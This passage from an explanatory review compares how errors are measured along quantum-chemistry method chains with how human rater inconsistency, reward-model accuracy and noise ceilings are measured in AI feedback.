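The closest equivalents for human feedback are to repeat a question, reverse the order of the answers, or change the wording. Someone with a settled view should usually answer the same way each time, though no law requires it.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated questions about kidney transplants to test how consistently people answered them. Participants read about two hypothetical patients and decided which should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 of these comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session. The order of the features and the left-right position of the patients changed each time to make repeats harder to recognise. The results cover 404 people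 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, out of 1,410 who took part.

On average, participants changed their answers to the repeated comparisons 6–20% of the time. They did so least when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and more often when the features were evenly split.

These percentages understate how inconsistent people are. Keswani and colleagues count how often a person departs from their own most common answer, so even someone who answers by flipping a coin scores at most 50%. If a person gives their usual answer 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, two of their answers will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%.

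*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found the same figure, 68.0%, in a much smaller test. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one answer drew on stored personal information and the other did not. Ten people came back three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them, including 17 of the 29 where their first preference had been slight and 34 of the 46 where it had been strong.

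The sample was only ten people. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 79%, and the difference between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. A move to "about the same" also counts as a change, so not every change was a reversal. The researchers nevertheless dropped the slight preferences from the data for their reward model. That probably made the labels more reliable, but it also meant that nobody tested the model on close comparisons.

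A changed answer may be a slip, or the person may have learned something. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each participant's choices in each session, and found that some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. These people may have been getting tired, in which case a developer should trust their early answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better. Other participants kept changing how much weight they gave to each feature. Slower participants were also slightly less consistent, which is hard to explain by carelessness alone. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well, because choices alone do not show why someone changed.

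### Changing the order or the wording

In an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Wu (2026) cites this in *Aligning to Illusions* as evidence that people have little insight into their own choices. The experiment is also as close as human judgement gets to a net-force test, because the stockings were identical and the experimenters could therefore tell that the preference was an error without consulting a better judge.

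Raters usually compare two different answers, so the next best check is to reverse their order. Recent evidence on order effects is reassuring but thin. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no overall preference among raters for the first or the second answer. Some raters could still favour the first and others the second, and these biases would cancel in the total, as errors in forces do. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reversed the order in 24 repeated comparisons, and no rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. However, the eight raters judged how similar two answers were, and there is little reason for similarity to depend on order.

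Wording seems to matter more. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests to an AI system are on a scale from 0 to 100. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same rater gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

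Two of the pairs show why it helps to look at individual raters as well as averages. In the pair about reverse-engineering software, 22.2% of raters changed their rating by more than 30 points, but these changes nearly cancelled, and the mean ratings were 48.2 and 49.3. The reactor requests had means of 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording shifted ratings in a common direction.

The requests may not have been equivalent. A single researcher judged that they were, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that one could treat any difference in wording as meaningful. A rater might reasonably think that someone who wants to ignore alarms is more dangerous than someone who asks about power output. Chemists do not have this problem, because sliding a molecule sideways changes nothing that affects its energy.

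One way around the problem is to ask raters whether two versions of their guidelines describe the same task. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study in which raters confirmed that they did, but paraphrasing the guidelines still reduced the agreement between raters from 0.81 to 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Feedback can also change with the format of the question. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared scores for single answers with side-by-side rankings of the same answers, and the two formats sometimes favoured different answers. When people ranked answers, their explanations focused on contrasts between them, for example that one seemed "a bit unnatural" next to the other. Both formats may record something real about what people like, so a developer cannot tell from the conflict which one to use.

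### Answers without a settled opinion

Survey researchers met this problem long before AI developers did. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people's answers to the same question asked months apart were only weakly related. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Such answers are called *non-attitudes*. A *constructed preference* is a judgement that someone forms on the spot from whatever considerations are prominent. Unlike a non-attitude, it contains some information about the person's values, but it may change in another setting.

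Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings. They found 44 cases in which the same person's scores for an identical answer to an identical prompt differed by at least 15 points. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Four more looked like mistakes, such as a high score for an answer that only repeated the question, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

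These proportions do not show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. The classification also depends on their judgement that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. That seems fair in general, though a rater may have been scoring the greeting relative to other models' replies on the same screen.

Wu tested whether raters would notice if someone switched their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and explained some of their choices. Four times per person, the page that asked for an explanation presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. People objected in only 9% of these 200 cases. One person, comparing explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, had picked the one that referred to Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the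 person praised its "specific and accurate information".

Wu takes this as evidence that the way a task is presented shapes people's preferences. But participants never saw the two answers together again, so they may have forgotten the text or trusted the page, and 40% of them showed some awareness of the switch at some point. Wu also did not ask them to choose again, so the results don't show that their original choices were unstable. The experiment more firmly supports a narrower conclusion, that a rater's explanation can be a poor record of what led to the choice. This is a problem for Keswani and colleagues' proposal to use people's reasons to tell learning from noise.

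### Removing inconsistent raters

A developer who can identify inconsistent raters can leave them out, but doing so seems to change the results less than Ghafouri and colleagues report for PluriHarms. They report that it flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points on the 100-point scale. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half as much. For the verdicts, they drew samples of five raters and counted 17 flipped prompts when they used only the more consistent half, and 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to combine the two counts, in which case filtering out the inconsistent raters flips the verdict for about 11% of prompts.

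This analysis also defines inconsistency differently from the repeat tests. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, and divided this by the variation across random prompts that the same person had rated. By this measure, someone who carefully separates harmless privacy questions from dangerous ones may count as less consistent than someone who gives them all about the same score. Filtering on it could therefore remove some of the most discerning raters.

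The more consistent raters also tended to judge requests as more harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and mean harm rating. Removing the inconsistent raters therefore makes the labels stricter, but the data do not show that the stricter labels are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves a reward model. They also could not predict from age, politics or other traits which raters would be inconsistent, so a developer cannot screen for inconsistency in advance.

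Sahoo and colleagues had better grounds for discarding structures with large net forces, because they had repeated some of the calculations with stricter settings and found that large net forces went with large errors. A developer can't rerun a rater with stricter settings, but repeating questions is inexpensive. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other items between a question and its repeat.

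A nonzero net force proves that the computed forces are wrong, and a chemist can recompute them with the same functional until the net force disappears. When a rater changes an answer, however, either answer might be the better one, or the rater might have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always reads "helpful" in a way the developer did not intend can pass every repeat test.

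## Measuring each quantum level against the next

A method that makes the same mistake every time will pass any repeat test. To find such mistakes, chemists run two neighbouring levels of the chain on the same molecules and measure how far apart the answers are. They usually report the *mean absolute error*, the average size of the difference regardless of its sign:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |E_lower − E_upper|,

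where the sum runs over n molecules or reactions. Some papers give the root-mean-square error instead, which squares the differences before averaging them and so gives more weight to large ones.

### Potentials against DFT

To test a potential, developers keep some DFT calculations out of its training data and compare its predictions with them. The result depends heavily on which calculations they keep out. Datasets often contain many snapshots of one molecule in motion, so a random selection would put nearly identical structures in both the training and test sets.

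*The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by holding out whole molecular formulas, about 2.5% for validation and another 2.5% for the final test. OMol25 has more than 140 million calculations on structures of up to 350 atoms, all done with the ωB97M-V functional. The energy error is for the total energy of a structure, and the force error is averaged over atoms.

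On 2.8 million structures with new formulas, the general-purpose potential UMA-M-1.1 has a mean error of 1.38 kcal/mol in energy and 0.13 kcal/mol/Å in force. The newer UMA-S-1.2 reaches 1.07 and 0.15. *DPA4* (2026) reports the lowest recent errors for a model that derives its forces from its energy, 0.92 kcal/mol and 0.117 kcal/mol/Å, with only 25 million parameters. Those errors are on the validation set, where UMA-M-1.1 has errors of 1.14 and 0.14. The forces are thus within about 5 meV/Å of DFT on average, a gap small enough that numerical noise in the labels would matter if OMol25 had much of it.

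Papers on materials often give energy errors per atom, which look much smaller than errors for a whole reaction. *The Inevitable Transition to Machine Learning in Quantum Chemistry* (2026) cites a general-purpose potential with an error of 18 meV per atom and warns against comparing this with chemical accuracy, which is about 43 meV (1 kcal/mol) for a whole reaction. If every atom in a 50-atom molecule were off by 18 meV in the same direction, the total would be off by about 21 kcal/mol. Some of that error would usually cancel between the two sides of a reaction, but the per-atom figure does not show how much.

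Levine and colleagues also break down the errors by type of chemistry and set harder tests. These are the results for UMA-M-1.1:

| Test | Energy error (kcal/mol) | Force error (kcal/mol/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| New formulas: neutral organic molecules | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| New formulas: biomolecules | 1.35 | 0.08 |
| New formulas: electrolytes | 1.56 | 0.16 |
| New formulas: metal complexes | 1.94 | 0.47 |
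| Reactions left out of training | 1.77 | 0.77 |
| Metal complexes from experimental crystal structures | 2.09 | 0.42 |
| Energy gaps between spin states | 7.73 | 1.19 |

The force error for unfamiliar reactions is about six times the error for new formulas in general. The spin-state test compares the same arrangement of atoms with different numbers of unpaired electrons, a difference that often determines how a metal complex behaves. Levine and colleagues found that larger models reduced the energy error on this test by only about a quarter. When they pulled clusters of molecules apart, the error of UMA-M-1.1 rose from 0.36 kcal/mol at short range to 3.18 beyond about 6 Å, a typical cutoff distance. UMA-S-1.2 reduced the long-range error to 0.74.

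A model can have low error on held-out data and still fail badly elsewhere. Lee and Dieng (2025), in *Are Neural Scaling Laws Leading Quantum Chemistry Astray?*, trained small models on up to 100,000 stable molecules. Error on held-out stable molecules fell as the training data grew. But the models predicted an almost flat energy curve for H₂ as its bond stretched, as if there were no bond to break.

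They then tested five leading potentials, four of them trained on OMol25. These did well on H₂, but their curves for other two-atom molecules, such as N₂ and F₂, had kinks or approached the wrong energies. OMol25 contains 61,498 two-atom systems, which cover all the elements in the test. All five potentials also predicted that two bare protons would bind with an energy of about 500 kcal/mol, although two positive charges repel at any distance.

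The proton test is rather unfair, since nobody would use such a potential on a system without electrons. The stretched molecules are a more realistic case, but Lee and Dieng computed their reference curves with *restricted* DFT, which makes electrons share orbitals in pairs even when a bond is breaking. Where its developers expected bonds to break, OMol25 used the *unrestricted* form, which lets the two electrons separate. The reference curves may therefore account for some of the gap at long distances, but they cannot explain the kinks.

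It might at least be possible to detect when a structure is unfamiliar to a potential. One common method is to train several potentials separately and see where their predictions differ. Shuang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this on tungsten. They trained the potentials on 30 slightly deformed crystals and 30 tiny spheres of metal, then applied them to structures with other kinds of defect. Every test structure was new by design, but the method flagged only 0.076% of them. The spheres had much larger training errors than the crystals, which pushed the threshold for a warning too high. A second method flagged 75.4% by checking whether a structure's features were outside the range of the training data. Both methods did much better when the training data were more uniform.

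### DFT against coupled cluster

The accuracy of a potential that matches DFT depends on the functional. Jacob's ladder sorts functionals by the information they use. Functionals on the lowest rung use only the electron density at each point. The second rung (GGA) adds how steeply the density changes there, and the third (meta-GGA) adds a measure of the electrons' kinetic energy. Hybrid functionals, on the fourth rung, mix in some of the exchange energy that Hartree–Fock computes from the occupied orbitals. Exchange is the energy effect of same-spin electrons avoiding each other. Double hybrids also use the empty orbitals. According to Luise and colleagues, computing time grows as N³ on the lower rungs but as N⁴, N⁵ or faster on the higher ones.

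The standard test is GMTKN55, a collection of 55 sets with 1,505 energy differences, including reaction energies, barriers, and the energies of weak interactions between and within molecules. Most of the reference values come from CCSD(T) extrapolated to an infinite basis set, as *Cross Learning between Electronic Structure Theories* (2025) notes. W4-17 is a narrower test, with the atomisation energies of 200 small molecules. Its reference values come from W4, a procedure that goes beyond CCSD(T) to include excitations of up to five electrons.

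Luise and colleagues used both to test Skala, a functional that contains a neural network. Skala uses the ingredients of the third rung and learns from data how the density in one place affects the energy in another. The developers trained version 1.1 on about 400,000 energy differences, most of them computed at the CCSD(T) level. They removed every training molecule that had more than two atoms and the same pattern of bonds as a molecule in the test sets. The table compares Skala with some common functionals, with all figures in kcal/mol.

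| Functional | Rung | GMTKN55, weighted | Reaction barriers (BH76) | Atomisation energies (W4-11) | Weakly bound pairs (S66) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| revPBE | GGA | 8.35 | 7.84 | 7.56 | 0.28 |
| r²SCAN | meta-GGA | 7.25 | 7.01 | 3.88 | 0.31 |
| B97M-V | meta-GGA | 5.56 | 4.15 | 2.87 | 0.13 |
| B3LYP | hybrid | 6.38 | 5.10 | 3.21 | 0.27 |
| ωB97M-V | hybrid | 3.23 | 1.33 | 2.08 | 0.14 |
| Skala 1.1 | meta-GGA ingredients plus learned terms | 2.80 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 0.07 |

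Errors tend to be lower higher up the ladder, but B97M-V beats B3LYP from a lower rung. Skala has the lowest weighted error in the comparison and is the best of eight functionals on 32 of the 55 sets, though it is not the best on barriers.

In the table, ωB97M-V, which supplied the labels for OMol25, is off by 1 to 2 kcal/mol on barriers and atomisation energies. The best potentials now reproduce it with an error of about the same size, so matching the labels more closely would bring limited gains. *Cross Learning between Electronic Structure Theories* compares potentials directly with coupled-cluster values and reports a similar result for PBE, a GGA functional lower on the ladder. One potential fitted to PBE calculations had a mean error of 11.23 kcal/mol on neutral molecules in GMTKN55, comparable to that of PBE itself.

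### What the weighted error means

The 2.80 kcal/mol for Skala is not the amount by which a typical prediction is wrong. The energies in GMTKN55 range from well under 1 kcal/mol to hundreds, and in a plain average the sets with large energies would dominate. The usual weighted error, WTMAD-2, therefore divides the mean error of each set by the set's typical energy. Bryenton and Johnson (2025), in *WTMAD-4*, write it as

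WTMAD-2 = Σ (N_i/1505) × (56.84/Ē_i) × MAD_i.

Here N_i is the number of energies in set i, Ē_i is their average size, MAD_i is the mean absolute error, and 56.84 kcal/mol is the average of Ē_i over all the sets. The 56.84 factor only converts the result to an energy. Without it, Skala's score is a relative error of about 5%.

Dividing by the typical energy weights the sets very unevenly. The set IL16 contains 16 pairs of oppositely charged ions with an average attraction of 109 kcal/mol, while BH76 contains 76 reaction barriers that average 18.6 kcal/mol. Under the formula, an error of 1 kcal/mol in the barriers counts about 28 times as much as the same error in the ion pairs. Typical functionals also make larger errors on barriers, so BH76 accounts for 10.26% of the total in Bryenton and Johnson's analysis and IL16 for 0.05%. *Performance of a minimally empirical local-hybrid density functional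 for molecular chemistry* (2026) notes that the three most influential sets contribute as much as the bottom 36 together.

A functional's developers can thus lower the score a lot by improving a few sets and neglecting many others. Bryenton and Johnson describe a functional fitted to WTMAD-2 that does poorly on the sets that barely count towards this score. Their alternative, WTMAD-4, bases the weights on the errors that well-behaved functionals usually make, so that each set contributes roughly 1–3%. These weights also involve judgement, since they adjusted some for how representative a set was and how good its reference data were. For a chemist with a particular problem, the error on the most similar set is more useful than the overall score.

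### Why some molecules are harder

On W4-17, Skala has a mean error of 0.92 kcal/mol for the 183 *single-reference* molecules, in which one arrangement of the electrons dominates. The mean error for all 200 molecules is 1.23 kcal/mol, which implies an average of about 4.6 kcal/mol for the other 17. The overall mean is close to chemical accuracy only because those 17 are a small share of the set.

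Standard DFT builds the density from a single arrangement, which describes those 17 *multi-reference* molecules poorly, so an approximate functional has more error to correct. Luise and colleagues also trained on no atomisation energies for such molecules, because they labelled the data with CCSD(T), which is unreliable for them. More data of the same kind would probably not close the gap, since CCSD(T) can't supply the labels the functional needs most.

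Reactions pose a similar problem, because molecules have partly broken bonds midway through a reaction. In *Reactive Chemistry at Unrestricted Coupled Cluster Level*, Allen, Li and colleagues (2025) computed energies and forces with unrestricted CCSD(T) for 3,119 configurations of small organic molecules. Of these, 950 were reactants, products or *transition states*, the highest-energy points on the way from reactants to products. Another 216 were near reaction paths, and 1,953 were very small molecules with stretched or compressed bonds.

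They compared the coupled-cluster forces with those of three DFT functionals. The root-mean-square error of DFT was 0.47–0.50 eV/Å for structures on or near a reaction path and 0.73–0.81 eV/Å for structures from a more exploratory search. Errors were generally larger away from stable geometries. The best potentials reproduce DFT forces with errors around a hundred times smaller, though for very different molecules. A potential can therefore match its DFT labels almost perfectly and still predict forces in the wrong direction for a reacting molecule.

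Allen and colleagues then trained a potential on about 270,000 DFT calculations plus part of an older dataset, and retrained a copy on the coupled-cluster data. Retraining improved the accuracy of its forces by more than 0.1 eV/Å. On reactions absent from the coupled-cluster data, it reduced the error in activation energy, the height of the barrier, from 0.377 to 0.252 eV (8.7 to 5.8 kcal/mol).

The improvement is large, but some of the original error came from the small basis set and restricted form used in the DFT calculations, not from the functional. The coupled-cluster data also left out structures where the method was likely to fail. Even after retraining, the error in the barriers was almost six times chemical accuracy, which Allen and colleagues think may partly reflect how little coupled-cluster data they had. In a test on 11 larger molecules, the potential's error in the energy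 needed to remove a hydrogen atom was about 11 kcal/mol.

### Coupled cluster against experiment

The corrections that separate a computed energy from a measured one can be much larger than chemical accuracy.

The largest correction is usually for the *zero-point energy*, the vibrational energy a molecule still has at absolute zero. Separating a water molecule into atoms takes about 233 kcal/mol if the nuclei are still. The vibration already supplies 13.3 kcal/mol of this, and relativistic effects lower the total by about 0.5 kcal/mol more. A correction for the motion of the nuclei adds back about 0.1. That leaves roughly 219 kcal/mol, in agreement with experiment. Treating the bonds of water as perfect springs would overestimate the zero-point energy by about 0.2 kcal/mol, a fifth of chemical accuracy.

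Calculations often leave out the innermost electrons to save time. *Machine-learning interatomic potentials achieving CCSD(T) accuracy for systems with extended covalent networks* (Ikeda, Forslund and colleagues, 2025) found that including them changed atomisation energies substantially but hardly affected the weak attraction between molecules. If the measurement took place at room temperature, the chemist must also subtract the heat that the molecule and its products had absorbed.

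Experimental atomisation energies also have to be derived, because hardly anyone measures them directly. Experimenters measure heats of combustion, ionisation energies or the energy needed to break one bond, and combine them. Compilers of older tables did this one substance at a time, so a mistake in an early entry carried over into every later entry that relied on it.

In 2001 the chemist Branko Ruscic and colleagues argued that all the major tables listed the heat of formation of the OH radical, a fragment of water, about 0.5 kcal/mol too high. The tables relied on an extrapolation from spectra, and a different route through ionised molecules gave the lower value. The total energy needed to split water into atoms was well established, so the error made one of its two bonds look too weak and the other too strong by the same amount. It also affected every reaction energy that compilers had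 calculated from the OH entry.

Ruscic's Active Thermochemical Tables address this by treating all the evidence as one network. Each measurement or high-level calculation gives the energy of some reaction, and so links the heats of formation of the substances in it. A program looks for the set of heats of formation that minimises

Σ (m_k − r_k)² / u_k²,

where m_k is the reported energy of reaction k, u_k is its uncertainty, and r_k is the energy that the candidate values would give. Precise results therefore count for more. If one experiment gives 10.0 ± 0.1 for a reaction and another gives 10.6 ± 0.3, the best value from these two alone is about 10.06. When a new result arrives, the program solves the whole network again, and the change spreads to every substance it affects. *FNO-CCSDTQ(5)Λ as an economical alternative for connected quintuple excitations contributions* (2026) already cites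 version 1.220 of the network.

Reported uncertainties are often too small, so before the final solution the program compares each result with the value implied by the rest of the network. If the two disagree by more than the stated uncertainty allows, the program enlarges that uncertainty, and it repeats this until the network is consistent. The published uncertainties are 95% intervals, and the interval for water is only a few hundredths of a kJ/mol because many independent routes lead to its value.

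The procedure works less well for substances with few links to the network. It can also go wrong if several results share a mistake, since together they may outweigh a correct one. Boron is a troublesome case. An older standard table gave the heat of formation of a single boron atom as 565 ± 5 kJ/mol, an uncertainty of more than 1 kcal/mol that grows in proportion to the number of boron atoms in a molecule. Barman and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Ruscic and David Bross ask whether the value should be revised again. When theory and experiment disagree about a boron compound, the error may therefore lie more in the experimental value than in the theory.

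For small single-reference molecules of light elements, CCSD(T) with a large basis set and all the corrections usually comes within 1 kcal/mol of experiment. Luise and colleagues say the wavefunction methods behind their new training data are at least this accurate, and Ikeda and colleagues describe that margin as smaller than typical experimental errors. *W4 theory for computational thermochemistry* aims for errors below 1 kJ/mol. For the small molecules W4 can handle, its results typically deviate from the Active Thermochemical Tables by about 0.1 kcal/mol. CCSD(T) does worse on multi-reference molecules such as ozone, where it is off by a few kcal/mol. For large complexes, the accuracy of CCSD(T) is disputed, and there are no comparably precise measurements.

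### What an average error can hide

All of these figures describe only the molecules tested, and a functional with a better overall score can be a worse choice for a particular problem. B3LYP has nearly twice the weighted error of ωB97M-V on GMTKN55, but Luise and colleagues' breakdown shows that it is far better at ranking different forms of the carbon cage C₆₀, with an error of 2.4 kcal/mol against 11.9 for ωB97M-V and 8.2 for Skala.

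A small error can also result from two large ones that cancel, and chemists sometimes count on this. ωB97M-V has an error of 2.1 kcal/mol for taking small molecules apart completely but only 0.6 for rearranging medium-sized organic ones, because most bonds stay similar and their errors cancel. CCSD(T) also benefits from cancellation. Its estimate of the effect of three electrons moving together usually makes bonds slightly too strong, while leaving out the effect of four makes them too weak. Where these errors don't balance, as in ozone, the method loses much of its accuracy.

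In DFT, the cancellation of errors is less visible. An approximate functional gives a slightly wrong electron density and also assigns a slightly wrong energy to any given density. If these errors have opposite signs, the total energy can look excellent, and training on energies alone may encourage the cancellation. Luise and colleagues therefore also tested Skala's dipole moments, which depend on how the electrons are distributed. The dipole errors were smaller than those of the seven other functionals tested, and they had fallen along with the energy errors during the last stage of training. This makes a hidden cancellation less likely, although a dipole moment summarises a density in only three numbers.

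A method's good average accuracy is least reassuring for stretched bonds. In Lee and Dieng's calculations, the energy needed to pull H₂ apart is 207 kcal/mol with restricted ωB97M-V and 109 with CCSD(T), which is exact for two electrons apart from basis-set error. An unrestricted calculation would remove most of the error in ωB97M-V, but the user has to know that a bond is breaking and choose that form. A potential trained on the restricted results will reproduce their error.

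For transition metals, such as iron and nickel, chemists know less about the errors at every level. GMTKN55 and W4-17 contain only main-group elements, such as carbon, oxygen and sulfur. Many metal complexes have several arrangements of electrons with similar energies, which makes both DFT and CCSD(T) less dependable. Precise gas-phase measurements are also scarce. In Levine and colleagues' test, UMA-M-1.1 is within about 2 kcal/mol of ωB97M-V for a typical metal complex, but it is much less certain how far ωB97M-V is from the complex's true energy.

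## Measuring reward models and raters against better judgement

In the feedback chain, developers express link errors as percentages. To measure a reward model's error, they set aside comparisons that it never saw in training, score both answers, and count how often the higher score goes to the answer the rater chose. *RMGAP* (2026), a test of 24 model configurations, uses this *pairwise accuracy*:

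accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[R(x, y_c) > R(x, y_r)].

Here x is the prompt, y_c the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. The bracket equals 1 when the inequality is true and 0 otherwise, so guessing gives 50%.

Accuracy contains less information than a chemist's mean absolute error because it keeps only the sign of each score difference. The size of the difference also matters when developers fit a reward model. A model that gives the chosen answer a 51% chance of winning gets the same accuracy score as one that gives it 99%.

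### Reward models against raters

*DualEval* (2026), a method for comparing language models, checked two reward models on prompts from an online arena where people vote between answers. It used only pairs with a clear human winner.

| Type of prompt | Pairs | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
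| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Over all 891 pairs, the proprietary model matches the human choice about 75% of the time and the public model about 62%. On coding, the 95% confidence interval for the public model runs from about 50% to 64%, so the model may do little better than guessing there. Both models would probably match human choices less often on the pairs that the test left out, where people saw no clear winner.

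Accuracy figures from different benchmarks often measure different things. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a benchmark with two parts. One has 16,000 choices by users of the website Chatbot Arena, and the other has pairs of responses to problems with known answers. A reward model that scores 80% on the first part usually agrees with the users, while one that scores 80% on the second usually recognises a correct answer.

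Reward models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* (2025) than on its predecessor, partly because the format is stricter. Most of the new version requires picking the one good answer among four, where guessing gives 25%. A model that got each pairwise comparison right 80% of the time, independently, would rank the good answer above all three others only 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time.

### How disagreement limits accuracy

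A model cannot match raters perfectly if they don't match one another. Suppose that every pair has one truly better answer, and that each rater independently picks it with probability r, which is above one half. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

a = r² + (1 − r)², which gives r = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

If raters agree on 73% of pairs, r is about 0.84. A model that always picked the better answer would match a single rater's label 84% of the time, and no model could do better on average. A model as good as a rater would score 73%, which is 11 points below this *noise ceiling*.

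In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,331 pairs of legal answers, people agreed about 80% of the time in a double-blind check, which puts the ceiling at 89%. But the check covered only about 67 of the pairs (5%). Agreement could easily be ten points higher or lower, so the ceiling might be between about 82% and 95%.

The formula also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that raters always get 46% of pairs right and toss a coin for the rest. They still agree 73% of the time (0.46 + 0.54/2), but now even a perfect model matches only 73% of the labels, because nobody can predict a coin toss. Other mixtures fall in between. If x = |2r − 1| measures how strongly raters favour one answer in a given pair, then

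agreement = ½ + ½ mean(x²), and ceiling = ½ + ½ mean(x).

Since x is between 0 and 1, its mean is at least mean(x²) and at most the square root of mean(x²). An agreement rate of 73% therefore means the ceiling is between 73% and 84%.

Pairs differ in difficulty. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared models' scores with human scores on 500 pairs. For one 70-billion-parameter reward model, the correlation was 0.25 across all pairs but 0.11 on the 65% that people disagreed about most. Part of that drop was unavoidable, because people's average scores for contested answers are close together, which leaves little variation to predict.

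People may also disagree without anyone making a mistake. If 84% of people prefer one answer and 16% prefer the other, two perfectly reliable raters will agree 73% of the time. A model with no information about the rater can then predict at most 84% of choices correctly, but one that is told who the rater is could in principle reach 100%.

Shared errors instead raise the calculated ceiling, because raters who make the same mistake agree more often. If many raters mistake a confident tone for accuracy, the reward model with the highest accuracy against their labels will also reward that tone, and it will score higher than a model that always picks the better answer.

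Benchmarks with several raters per pair can also overstate how well one rater predicts the others. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic design preferences, five designers judged each pair. The paper estimates how well one designer predicts the other four as the average share of the panel on the majority side, 74.1%, but that share includes the designer's own vote. When the panel splits 3–2, the formula gives 60%, yet a designer in the majority faces a 2–2 tie among the other four, and a designer in the minority disagrees with three of them. Five people tossing coins would average 69% by this formula, so the designers agreed only slightly more than chance. The paper's other ceiling, 76.7%, gives half credit for 3–2 splits, which implies that almost half the pairs split this way.

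### When models agree with one another more than people do

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, tested language models on SEAHORSE, a dataset in which people judge whether the source article supports a summary. Six general-purpose models matched the raters' labels 70–74% of the time, about as often as the raters agree with each other (73%). But the labels could be predicted better, since an older model trained specifically on SEAHORSE had a correlation of 0.59 with them, compared with 0.50 for the best general-purpose model.

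Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, their scores against the raters would imply that they were right on about 85% and 80% of summaries. They would then agree only 71% of the time if their errors were independent. To agree 89% of the time, they would have to be wrong together on about 12% of summaries, four times the rate expected from independent errors. Alternatively, they may give the same verdict on borderline summaries where people disagree. Gehrmann suggests that both models rely on similar features in the text. In either case, agreement from a second model is weaker evidence than agreement from a second person.

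*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pattern in the training data of an open reward model. The model had trained on 160,800 human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, but it matched only 74% of the human choices in them. An earlier version, trained on other datasets, had matched 57%. When Revel and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to judge the same answers, it agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model had agreed with them, but on only 34% of the pairs where both had disagreed.

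The raters may have mislabelled many of those disputed pairs, in which case the reward model was right where it differed from the labels. Or the two models may share a narrow standard for what counts as helpful or harmless. The labels alone can't settle this, and a third model might have the same bias.

### Raters against experts

One way to look for shared errors is to compare raters with people who know more, much as chemists compare DFT with CCSD(T). Two older studies that did this got different results. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had people compare summaries of online posts. The hired raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so there was no sign of a link error. In 2021 Freitag and colleagues at Google asked professional translators to mark errors in machine translations that crowd workers had already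 scored. The translators ranked the translation systems in a substantially different order, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Much of the difference between the studies is probably because judging a translation takes skills that many crowd workers lack, while anyone can read a short post and its summary.

Such a comparison is informative only if the experts are reliable. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this for AI safety research in *TASTE*, a benchmark unrelated to the design dataset of the same name. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 research proposals written by the language model Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them judged each group of proposals, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs. Baig and colleagues measured agreement only between researchers who had not discussed the proposals with each other.

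Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time. By the formula above, even a judge who was always right would match one of these experts at most 62% of the time. Comparing ordinary raters with a single expert would therefore mostly measure the expert's noise.

To get a usable benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time, while the best model tested, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time. The models' agreement rates have a margin of error of about ten points, and almost all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

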